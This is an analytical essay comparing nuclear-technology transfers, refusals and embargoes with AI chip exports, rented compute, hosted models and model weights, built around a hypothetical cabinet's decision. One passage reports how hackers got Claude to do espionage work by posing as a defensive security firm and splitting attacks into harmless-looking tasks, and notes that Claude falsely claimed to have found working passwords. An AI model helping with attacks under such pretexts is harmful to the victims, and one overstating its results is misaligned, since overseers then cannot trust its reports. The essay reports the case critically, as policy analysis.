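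In *Hinge Points* (2023), Hecker puts much of the blame on Washington, arguing that it abandoned the framework over a uranium programme that was still far from producing a bomb, and so released plutonium that was ready to use. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later wrote that the uranium intelligence was the hammer he had been looking for to break the agreement. North Korea could also cite the late reactors and the lack of diplomatic relations as evidence that the other side did not intend to keep its promises.

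Both accounts can be true. A breach was likely to be caught at Yongbyon but unlikely to be caught anywhere else, so North Korea had reason to cheat elsewhere. The United States was also likely to stop delivering, so North Korea had less to lose by cheating. A government that had always wanted a bomb would start a second programme, but so might one that wanted insurance against an unreliable supplier. American intelligence could detect the equipment more easily than it could determine the motive.

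The technology that the United States and its partners supplied did not contribute to North Korea's bomb. North Korea had burned the oil, and the reactors were unfinished shells without nuclear parts. The 2006 test almost certainly used plutonium from North Korea's own reactor. Staging the deliveries therefore kept the suppliers from helping to arm North Korea, although it did not prevent the country from building a bomb. The eight-year freeze was also valuable, but the parties did little with the time to reach a lasting settlement.

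#### Time to respond to a breach

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran measured safety by breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb if it abandoned the limits. The deal lengthened this from two or three months to about a year. *AI Breakout Time* proposes a similar design for a pause in AI development, with limits set low enough that inspectors would catch a violator well before it reached a dangerous capability. The paper attributes the Iran deal's collapse to political pressures that had little to do with its use of breakout time.

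That defence is fair as far as the inspections go. By the time President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the main limits. But a requester still has to consider that the holder may leave, for whatever reason. An AI agreement would also be harder to keep effective, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability, whereas the time needed to enrich uranium changes slowly. A limit that gave a year's warning when signed could give a month's warning a few years later.

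### What a recipient of AI keeps

The forms of AI transfer differ in how well they meet these conditions.

| Form of transfer | Can the holder watch its use? | Can the holder withdraw it? | What does the recipient keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped chips | Poorly: inspectors can count chips, but a count does not reveal what they are computing | No, though the holder can stop later shipments and support | The chips until they wear out, and any models trained on them |
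| Rented compute | Partly: the provider can measure use, but a front company can hide the customer | Yes, if the owner of the data centre cooperates | Models and data already copied out |
| Hosted model | Fairly well: the provider can log and filter requests, but users can open false accounts | Yes, within a day | Answers, code and designs, including material for training another model |
| Model weights | No | No | The whole model, with the safeguards removed if it likes |

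Chips can still support a bargain if the holder sells them slowly. In December 2025 President Trump decided to let China buy Nvidia's H200, which was about 30% more powerful than the best Chinese chip. Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, thought the number sold mattered more than the decision to sell. He recommended limiting sales and using each shipment as leverage, as the administration had done with buyers in the Middle East. A buyer that already has two million chips has less to lose than one still waiting for next year's shipment. But Trump seemed to have announced the sale without getting anything from China in return. The leverage is also temporary, because Huawei expected to match the H200 by late 2027.

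AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests tying the quality of exported chips to the performance of China's own chips and keeping the American advantage in compute fixed. This resembles the constant gap in the knowledge-sharing example. The proposal would make sales more predictable, but it would not limit what the buyer does with the chips. To make the sales conditional, Washington would also have to ask for something in return that it could check.

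The main problem with rented compute is identifying the customer, because a holder cannot threaten to withdraw computing power if it doesn't know who is using it. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Aqib Zakaria estimates that in October 2026 China had chips of its own design equal to about a million Nvidia H100s and could rent almost as much computing power again in Southeast Asia. He stresses that the rented amount is hard to measure.

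Rhodium Group considers a deal that would send Chinese customers through large American cloud companies, which could at least identify them. Compared with strict enforcement, that policy would cut the American compute advantage in 2030 from 17 times to five if China's own chip production grows weakly, and from five times to three if it grows well. The United States therefore gives up least when China can make its own chips. But China would also lose least from being cut off in that case, so it would accept only modest limits in exchange for access.

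### Access by permission

AI companies already limit who can use their models' most dangerous capabilities. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, to find and repair flaws in important software. In September, OpenAI announced that only a small group of testers would have GPT-6 Astra's full abilities in computer security, while the public version refuses advanced security requests. A hospital in the hills could use the public version of such a model without anyone there gaining a tool for attacking ports.

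The tiers pass part of the test well, because the company can watch what customers do and cut off a single customer. But some customers will keep something valuable after losing access, such as a list of flaws in other people's software. The tiers also don't require customers to give up building their own models, so they can reduce misuse of this model but not of any that customers build later.

The US government's June licensing order for Anthropic's models, with its later exemption for trusted partners, added another set of tiers. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system in which officials decide which models the public may use, which only approved users may use, and which nobody may use. He says China is moving the same way by requiring its most capable models to be closed and available only to approved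 users. Each government fears that the other will attack its networks with AI models.

MacCarthy also points out a drawback of being able to withdraw a model. The June order revealed a "kill switch" for American AI, and other countries will now hesitate to give up Chinese models when American ones could disappear overnight for undisclosed reasons. To enforce its conditions, a holder must be able to cut off customers who break them, but it must also convince honest customers that it won't cut them off. An order that cuts off every customer at once undermines that assurance, which published rules and a right of appeal would strengthen.

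The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* makes a commercial version of the argument, that customers who cannot rely on American companies will turn to competitors. It accepts restrictions on strategic rivals, so it mainly supports treating the hill government's neighbours generously. It also cites a Chinese model, released in June and reportedly trained on Chinese chips, that may match Mythos in computer security. If that is correct, access to Mythos is worth much less to China than it was in the spring, and China would concede less to get it.

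MacCarthy would base access on safety testing. Authorised auditors would check every model for dangers in computer security, biological weapons and loss of human control, and American hosting companies would refuse to host foreign open-weight models that had not passed. A rule that applies to everyone's models is less insulting than one aimed at a single country. But auditors can establish only how a model behaves during testing, and a government can still misuse a model that passed.

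### Offering to lift restrictions

A holder of technology can also use its refusal to share it as a bargaining chip. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China in order to win a mutual deal. Their subtitle calls this trading throttling for pacing, meaning that the United States would give up some of its power to hold China back and both countries would slow down.

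In the example of the race, China is the laggard, two years behind, and would rather try to win than stop. Throttling could reduce its chance of winning from 30% to 15%, at which point it would prefer the deal. But if the United States throttled so hard that China's chance fell to 4%, the United States would no longer gain from the deal, and China would have good reason to doubt that it would keep its side. The threat works best if it is strong enough to bring China to the table and if China can see exactly what would end the throttling. Amodei's advice to seek coordination with China while maintaining export controls leaves out the second condition.

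The United States could, for example, throttle the supply of lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Nick Brown, of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, told ChinaTalk that China imported about 90 of one advanced type a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, he said, China could approach or even reach parity with the United States in making AI chips within a decade. Most of the machines come from ASML, a Dutch company, so a US threat to throttle the supply depends on Dutch cooperation. According to an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, allies have less reason to join US controls if Washington might trade them away, and companies have more reason to keep their Chinese customers in the hope that the controls will be relaxed.

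The two countries might not need to offer each other anything in return for limits if both thought that racing was dangerous enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that each choose how fast to develop AI. When the risk of catastrophe is high, both keeping to a safe pace is an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by speeding up alone, and both racing is not. When the risk is intermediate, either outcome can be an equilibrium, so the companies could be stuck in a race that both would prefer to leave. Governments that fear military defeat, however, may race at levels of risk where profit-seeking companies would not. ChinaTalk doubts that the United States needs an agreement before it slows down, since its lead would shrink less than many people expect. If that is right, the United States can wait for better terms.

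In November 2026 Washington combined pressure with talks. The L.A. Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent secured the new restrictions on rented chips hours before leaving for a summit in Shenzhen. Bessent was due to meet China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, to discuss safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and an emergency channel. Their earlier meetings had produced an agreement in principle to coordinate but few tangible results. The restrictions signalled resolve, but they could serve as an offer only if China learned what it would have to do to have them lifted.

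In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, a former American arms-control official considers China unlikely to make robust commitments on AI safety or to keep any it makes. That is a strong reason not to trade chips for a general pledge to develop AI responsibly, which nobody could check. This doubt matters less for a limit on large training runs in data centres that foreign inspectors may enter, because China could lose the next shipment of chips if it broke the limit. But China would have to let the inspectors in, and the United States would probably have to open its own data centres in return.

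## Whether refusal keeps the technology away and whether recipients misuse it

The coastal cabinet had to guess both a, the chance that the hill government gets the model anyway, and m_T, the chance that it misuses a model the coast hands over. Researchers can check such guesses against decades of outcomes for nuclear technology, but only a few years of outcomes for AI. Much of the AI evidence also comes from companies and governments with an interest in the answer.

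### Counting what nuclear help led to

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) covers more than 2,000 agreements from 1950 to 2000 in which one state promised another nuclear help for peaceful purposes. It found that recipients were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they faced a military threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk. Fuhrmann argues in his dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, that such help leaves a country with trained people and a nuclear bureaucracy, which make a bomb easier to build and more tempting. He concludes that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

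*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) looked only at sensitive assistance, which means helping a country design or build a bomb, supplying it with a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or helping it build a plant that could produce such material. Help with ordinary reactors did not count. Of the 156 countries studied from 1945 to 2000, 12 received sensitive assistance. After allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances, Kroenig found that a country that had received it was about eight times as likely to acquire the bomb in a given year as a similar country that had not. Having heavy industry multiplied that yearly likelihood about thirty times. But acquiring the bomb is so rare that only three of the 12 recipients, China, Israel and Pakistan, had done so by 2000.

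Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) lists 28 countries that built, began or inherited power reactors and never pursued a nuclear weapon. Of the 17 countries that did pursue one between 1954 and 2009, only five had begun a nuclear energy programme first, and only Argentina already had a power reactor running.

In countries with a power reactor running or under construction, the chance of starting a weapons programme was 0.51% a year, compared with 0.20% elsewhere. If only running reactors are counted, the chance was 0.17% in countries with one and 0.25% elsewhere. The 0.51% figure is based on about four cases, including Iran, whose reactor project had stopped when its weapons programme began. Miller ran nine statistical models, most of which allowed for wealth and industry, and found no clear effect in any of them. In one, countries with an energy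 programme had 40% higher odds of seeking a bomb, but he had too few cases to distinguish that from no effect.

### Why the studies disagree

Fuhrmann, Miller and Kroenig disagree partly over what counts as help. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. Fuhrmann counts them as having received help, while Miller counts them as having no energy programme. Kroenig leaves out power reactors. All three could be roughly right if enrichment and reprocessing plants help spread nuclear weapons and power stations mostly do not.

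A harder problem is that governments that want a bomb also seek help. Suppose 10 of 100 countries want one. Five of those 10 obtain help, as do nine of the other 90. Four of the 10 eventually build a bomb, two with help and two without, and none of the other 90 do. The help makes no difference, since two in five succeed either way. Yet 2 of the 14 recipients have the bomb (14%), compared with 2 of the 86 other countries (2.3%), so recipients look about six times as likely to get it.

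The suppliers' choices probably add to this distortion. In his dissertation, Fuhrmann found that states pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive nuclear technology, and that states that had legally renounced them were less likely. His 2009 paper, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, finds very little sign that worries about proliferation guided the suppliers.

Kroenig tried to separate help from motive by repeating his analysis on only the 18 countries that had a weapons programme. Help still raised the risk, but about fourfold instead of eightfold, as one would expect if motive explained part of the original result. When he matched recipients with countries of similar wealth, industry and security, the recipients' risk was more than 13 times as high. But matching cannot account for differences nobody measured, such as how badly each country's leaders wanted a bomb.

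With so few cases, the results also depend on how each researcher classifies a few countries. Kroenig describes Egypt as a state that suppliers turned away and that never built a bomb, yet he also lists it as a recipient of French help in 1980. Miller finds that four of the nine countries that sought a bomb alongside an energy programme succeeded (about 44%), compared with three of the eight that had no such programme (about 38%). If North Korea is counted as having an energy programme, because of the unfinished reactors it got under the Agreed Framework, the rates become 50% and about 29%.

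Miller also explains why nuclear power stations might not lead to bombs even though they train people with relevant skills. The stations usually come with inspectors and give foreign intelligence agencies something to watch, and a country that depends on imported fuel has more to lose from sanctions. When he wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power stations but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type. His finding is therefore mostly about technology that came with conditions, so it is better evidence for the foreign minister than for the colleague who would share first and ask for nothing. A hosted model is rather like a reactor that needs imported fuel, because the coast can monitor it and switch it off. Handing over the weights is more like handing over an enrichment plant.

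In the 1970s the United States pressed other suppliers not to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Miller judges that in every case the United States at least partly succeeded in stopping the sale or tightening the safeguards. Pakistan still got the bomb, with Chinese help that included a weapon design. American pressure had delayed Pakistan's program but could not stop China from helping, because China wanted the program to succeed.

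### China, India and Iraq

In October 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a sample atomic bomb. From 1958 to 1960 it supplied key parts for a uranium-enrichment plant at Lanzhou and a plutonium plant at Jiuquan, and trained Chinese technicians. Kroenig attributes the help partly to Soviet fears that the United States would attack China after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958. As relations worsened, the Soviet Union told China in June 1959 that it would not deliver the bomb, and in the summer of 1960 it withdrew its advisers. China tested a bomb on 16 October 1964, using uranium from the Lanzhou plant.

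The Soviet Union had withheld a finished nuclear weapon after delivering much of what China needed to make one. Ending the aid may still have delayed China's first nuclear test, since Chinese engineers had to finish the plants and design the bomb themselves, but nobody knows when China would have tested with continued help. When Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their common border in 1969, China had nuclear weapons that Soviet aid had helped it build.

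Canada agreed in 1956 to build India a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement provided for no inspections. India separated plutonium from the reactor's fuel in its own plant and set off a nuclear explosion on 18 May 1974. India called the explosion peaceful and said it had kept its promise. Canada disagreed and ended its nuclear cooperation with India. India lost much of its access to foreign nuclear technology, and the United States did not agree to resume nuclear trade until 2008. But India kept the reactor and ran it until 2010.

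An AI agreement that allowed only "peaceful use" would probably lead to the same quarrel. If the hill government used the model to search port software for flaws, it could say it was protecting its own ports, and the coast would have to guess whether that was true.

Iraq went without much of the help that China received. After Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, Iraq spent a decade trying different ways to enrich uranium, and Kroenig lists several that failed. Even so, Miller judges that Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War ended the programme. American intelligence had underestimated the work, partly because analysts expected Iraq to use a power reactor. In 1983 the CIA reported that it could find no identifiable weapons programme. A refusal can therefore make a programme slower and harder to detect. If the coast gave the hill government no accounts, the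 coast would lose the logs that might show what the hill engineers were working on.

### What states did with the bomb

All three studies count bombs and the programmes to build them, but the cabinet's rule is about misuse. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the nine countries that now have them have owned them for more than 500 years in total. If the chance of use was the same and independent in each of those years, this record rules out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly chance above about 0.6% (3 divided by 500). At 0.6% a year, the chance that a given owner uses the bomb within twenty years is about 11%, above the 9.25% at which the coast should refuse in the basic example. The true chance may be far lower, but the record is too short to prove it.

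The record on coercion is worse. In 1999, a year after its nuclear tests, Pakistan sent troops into the Indian-held district of Kargil in Kashmir. The political scientist S. Paul Kapur argues that the bomb made Pakistan bolder because its leaders expected nuclear weapons to limit India's response. But Pakistan had also gone to war over Kashmir before it had the bomb, so the bomb was at most one reason for the incursion.

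Recipients have also become suppliers. China gave Pakistan enriched uranium and a bomb design in the 1980s, two decades after Soviet help to China ended. Between 1987 and 2002 Pakistan, largely through A. Q. Khan's network, passed nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Kroenig observes that one can read much of the history of the bomb's spread as a chain of such transfers. The coastal cabinet's rule leaves out the risk that a recipient will pass the technology on. If there were a 10% chance that the hill government would pass the model to another group, and a 30% chance that this group would then misuse it as destructively as the hill government might, the cabinet should add three percentage points to m_T.

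### The American rule on rented chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. In October 2023 it extended the restriction to chips shipped to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. That wording did not clearly cover a Malaysian data centre that kept the chips and rented out their computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers.

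The licence requirement of November 2026 closes this gap. It applies if a supplier knows that companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo will get access through a data centre to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's peak speed with the size of the numbers it works on. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

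Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to the combined capacity of data centres that share work, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a job between linked sites. The limit also covers a data centre that bought its chips for other customers and later takes on Chinese customers. Centres that were already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. According to National Law Review, a centre's refusal to provide enough information is a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping.

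Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence regardless of who the data centre's customers are, because the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for approved companies.

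A Chinese company can still do useful work below the limit. DeepSeek said that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. With 750 of these chips, the training would take about five months. V3 is far behind today's frontier, but the same chips could run a newer model for paying customers or for hackers. Under the published wording, a company could rent up to the limit at each of several unlinked data centres. Chips spread out this way would be little use for training one large model, which needs chips that work closely together, but they could run many copies of a finished one.

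The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that the department had long advised that a company selling computing capacity was not exporting anything, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. The department now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals. Enforcement is also uncertain, because BIS, which has to enforce the rule, announced that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes that as a sign that the government was divided.

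### Smuggling and the gap in compute

Limits on rentals do not affect chips that smugglers have already taken into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think-tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range is a reason for caution about any single figure, including the Institute for Progress's estimate that smuggled chips supply a fifth of China's compute. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive said there was no evidence of any diversion. American prosecutors have since charged several groups of alleged smugglers, including the Supermicro defendants. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added seven South-East Asian firms to its Entity List, which restricts what foreign companies can buy from the United States. They include Megaspeed, a Singapore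 company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

If Washington could stop both smuggling and unregulated rentals, the gap in compute would widen quickly. Rhodium Group's ratios compare the computing power installed in the United States with all that is available to Chinese firms. The transactional policy is the deal with American cloud companies. Under robust enforcement, Washington also withdraws the licences to sell Nvidia's H200.

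| Policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chip production grows weakly | In 2030, if it grows well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Robust enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

These results come from a model and depend on its assumptions about factories that do not yet exist. Enforcement accounts for most of the difference in 2027, when the ratio would be 6 to 1 without it. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled policy between the two is most likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's technology advisers keep gaining and losing influence.

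Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. At that pace, doubling the American compute advantage over China from sixfold to twelvefold would set China back by five or six months, if Chinese companies could catch up only by using more chips.

### How far behind the models are

Chinese companies have other ways to catch up, and the gap between models is smaller than one would expect from the gap in chips. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. ChinaTalk's more recent estimate is similar, at six or seven months. Three years of chip controls had not kept Chinese companies more than about a year behind for long, although the gap might have been smaller without the controls.

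For a small requester such as the hill government, open-weight models matter more than the chip ratio, because it can download a model even if it cannot train one. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, including American ones, were on average about three months behind the best closed ones. If a comparable model will be free to download in seven months, refusing gives the coast seven months to patch its ports, after which a is close to 1. The delay could grow if China keeps its best models closed, as MacCarthy says it has begun to do.

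Distillation may explain part of how Chinese companies keep up. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed some 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. China's commerce ministry has called such accusations groundless. DeepSeek had earlier been suspected of distilling OpenAI's models. It said in 2025 that its R1 model had not learned by copying their reasoning, but acknowledged that its training data from the web contained text written by AI.

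Anthropic holds the account records, so outsiders can't easily check who was behind the accounts. Even if its count of exchanges is right, it doesn't measure how much a model improved. A few well-chosen answers might improve a model more than a million routine ones, and some heavy users are only comparing the hosted model with their own. The accusation is better evidence that a company can't fully control who uses a hosted model than that Chinese progress depends on copying.

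### Whether refusal speeds up self-reliance

Jeffrey Ding's warning that chip controls may push China to make its own chips is plausible. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's. If Washington cuts off the supply, the company spends that money on Huawei's chips instead. Executives and commentators who oppose tighter controls add that such controls would end China's dependence on American compute and the leverage it gives the United States.

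But China wanted its own chips long before the controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and in 2015 its industrial plan, Made in China 2025, set targets for replacing foreign technology. It has also discouraged companies from buying some American chips that Washington was willing to sell. Rhodium Group describes Beijing as trying to do without American chips to build up its own industry. If so, selling China more chips might not slow that effort much.

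Rhodium Group's figures allow a rough test. Suppose that Ding's effect is as large as it could be in this model, so that Chinese chip production grows well under robust enforcement and weakly under the transactional policy. The American advantage in 2030 is then 5 to 1 under either policy. Even in this worst case for the controls, enforcement gives the United States a larger lead in the years before 2030. If the effect is any smaller, enforcement also leaves the United States further ahead in 2030.

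The comparison stops in 2030, however, and after that China would be in a better position with a strong chip industry of its own than if it still rented from American companies. The comparison also leaves out the harm from Chinese retaliation and the lost revenue that American chipmakers could have spent on research.

Whether refusal works depends largely on whether the holder also restricts the means of production. If the United States bans chip sales to China but its allies keep selling lithography machines there, Chinese chipmakers gain guaranteed customers and can still buy the equipment to supply them. The November rule partly closes this gap by making it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers. The Soviet Union made the same mistake with China when it withheld the bomb after supplying parts for the plants to make it.

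### An espionage campaign that used Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it called GTG-1002 had used its Claude Code tool to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers told Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests, and they split the attacks into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

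By Anthropic's account, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, including searching for weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and sorting stolen data. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack. A few of the attacks succeeded. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, and over the next ten days it closed accounts, warned the victims and contacted the authorities.

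Independent researchers could confirm very little of this. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish the technical traces, such as internet addresses and file signatures, that security companies normally release so that others can look for the same attacker. Several researchers complained that without these details they could not check the link to China or the share of the work that Claude had done. Anthropic also had to correct its report, which first said that Claude made thousands of requests per second. Claude had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second. China's embassy in Washington denied that China was involved. Anthropic stands to benefit from the story because it sells AI for cyber defence and campaigns for tighter controls on China, but the report also embarrassed it by showing that hackers had got round its safeguards.

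If Anthropic is right about who did it, the case is evidence about both of the cabinet's guesses. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and in September 2025 it had extended the ban to mostly Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. The ban kept out customers who followed the rules, but a state-sponsored group gained access anyway and misused it. The misuse was espionage, which does far less harm than the mass casualties the cabinet fears. The case also cannot be used to estimate m_T, because nobody knows how many state agencies use Claude without attacking anyone.

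Anthropic also discovered the campaign only because the model ran on its machines. If the hackers had downloaded the weights of an equally capable model, no company would have had a record of their requests. The coast would have such a record if it hosted the model for the hill government, but, like Anthropic, it would have difficulty persuading anyone else of what the record showed. To punish a breach without appearing to invent one, it would need an auditor who could read the logs and whom both governments had accepted in advance.

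## Whether refusal leads to war and who would win it

The defence minister would agree to the request because he expects that refusing would lead to a war that the coast might lose. In the basic example, the cabinet put the chance of war at 5% and the chance of losing that war at 40%, without evidence for either number. Many past refusals could be studied, but the requester very rarely thought that its survival depended on the answer.

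### The oil embargo of 1941

By the summer of 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years, and it bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In late July its troops moved into southern Indochina, where they could threaten British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. On 26 July President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, so Japan could no longer pay for American goods without a licence. Britain and the Dutch authorities also froze Japanese assets.

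The freeze soon stopped the oil completely, and Japan's stocks would last two years at most. On 6 September its leaders resolved to be ready for war by the end of October if talks had not succeeded. In November they offered to leave southern Indochina in return for oil, but the United States wanted them out of China as well. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, nineteen weeks after the freeze.

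Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended a full embargo. Irvine Anderson and Jonathan Utley argue that he meant to let some oil through, but that officials led by Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, prevented this by never releasing the money Japan needed to pay for it. Waldo Heinrichs, in *Threshold of War* (1988), thinks Roosevelt wanted the embargo, partly to discourage Japan from attacking the Soviet Union. If Anderson and Utley are right, officials can make a refusal much harsher than the cabinet decided it should be.

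Historians also dispute the embargo's part in causing the war. Jeffrey Record, in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (2009), argues that the embargo left Japan to choose between war and submission. Michael Barnhart, in *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987), gives more weight to the army's long search for an empire that could fight without foreign supplies. Japan's leaders decided on 2 July 1941, more than three weeks before the freeze, to advance southward even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. The embargo probably explains why the war came in 1941 better than it explains why Japan was expanding.

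Japan also expected to grow weaker relative to the United States even if the oil kept flowing, because Congress had voted in 1940 for a much larger navy. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of the American fleet's strength in late 1941 to about 30% in 1944. Under Fearon's condition for war, a decline that steep can be reason enough to fight.

Japan could escape its oil shortage by going to war and seizing the Dutch oilfields. The hill army would have more trouble capturing a model, because the coast could erase the weights before soldiers reached the data centre.

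The embargo also took away something Japan already depended on. Refusing the hill government a model it has never used would do less immediate damage than switching off one that helps run its hospitals and power grid. The foreign minister's plan for staged access therefore has a risk, because each new stage would make a later withdrawal more like the embargo. The coast could promise to keep the medical accounts open even after a breach, but then the hill government would have less to lose by cheating.

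### Refusals that brought no war

Most refusals of dangerous technology have ended without fighting. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to keep advanced computers, machine tools and other equipment from the Soviet bloc. Soviet agencies bought, copied and stole what they could, but the Soviet Union did not go to war over the controls. In the 1970s, the United States tried to stop five countries from buying enrichment and reprocessing technology, and none of them attacked it. India did not attack it either during its decades of nuclear isolation. China fought Soviet troops in 1969, nine years after the Soviet Union withdrew its advisers, but they fought over a disputed border.

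Such cases leave a lot of doubt about w, the chance that refusal leads to war. Even if a historian found twenty refusals closely comparable to the coast's, and none had led to war, we could rule out with 95% confidence only values of w above about 14%. If w were 14%, the coast should transfer the model whenever the chance of misuse is below 13.3%, compared with 9.25% when w is 5%. The real cases are not closely comparable, because South Korea and Taiwan relied on the United States for protection and Brazil had no realistic way of attacking the United States.

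The hill government might also attack the coast's data centres without invading. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), collected the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or considered doing so. Both were more likely if the two states had fought before, if their foreign policies were far apart, or if the country with the programme was highly autocratic. The hill people have fought the coast, and their government opposes it on most things, but the coast has an elected cabinet.

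Many of the attacks, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, came during wars that had started for other reasons. In peacetime, governments have often considered an attack and decided against it. American officials discussed striking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, Soviet officials raised the idea with other governments in 1969, and the Pentagon planned to bomb Yongbyon in North Korea in 1994. Both China and North Korea became established nuclear powers.

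The record since 2000 is less reassuring. Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But neither country attacked had a nuclear weapon yet, while the coast already has its model and could use it to strike back.

### A laboratory test of the fear of decline

Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* tested, in an experiment with students, whether people are more willing to fight when they expect to deal with a stronger rival for longer. An experiment can vary people's expectations about the future, which historians cannot do with the events of 1941.

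He recruited 72 students and paired them anonymously by computer. In each period, player A proposed how to divide a prize worth one point, and player B accepted or rejected the offer. A rejection led to a lottery that cost both players 0.2 points and gave the winner the whole prize for as long as the game lasted. Player A had a 30% chance of winning the lottery in the first period and a 70% chance in every later one. After each period, the game had a 30% chance of continuing for half the students and a 70% chance for the other half. Each student played two rounds, facing everyone else in a group of twelve in each, and earned a dollar a point for one round chosen at random.

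Player B is about to become the weaker side. In the longer game, fighting at once is worth 2.13 points to B on average. Accepting is worth at most 1.56, even if A offers the entire first prize, so B should always fight. In the shorter game, fighting is worth 0.80 and accepting is worth up to 1.07, so B should accept any offer of at least 0.73.

| First-period offers that B rejected | Shorter game | Longer game |
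|---|---|---|
| All offers, first round of play | 55% | 54% |
| All offers, second round of play | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, first round of play | 24% | 43% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, second round of play | 35% | 61% |

Across all offers, Tingley found that the students fought more in the longer game only after some practice, and that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The result is much clearer for generous offers, which are the better test because B has little reason to reject them except fear of what comes later.

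The theory predicted the direction of the effect but not its size. In the longer game, it predicted that B would reject every offer, but B accepted more than a third. In the shorter game, it predicted that no bargains would fail, but about half did, partly because A offered too little. The second-round average was 0.63.

Nobody can infer the coast's w from these percentages, since the students risked a few dollars and answered to no army or electorate. But the experiment suggests that a requester has more reason to fight if it expects the holder's advantage to last. The coast might therefore run a smaller risk of war by refusing for two years than by refusing indefinitely, if it could convince the hill government that the refusal would end on time.

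### How often the weaker side wins

*How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), by the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft, examines about two centuries of conflicts in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other, measured by population and armed forces. The weaker side won about 29% of them. That share rose from 12% in the first half of the nineteenth century to 55% between 1950 and 1998.

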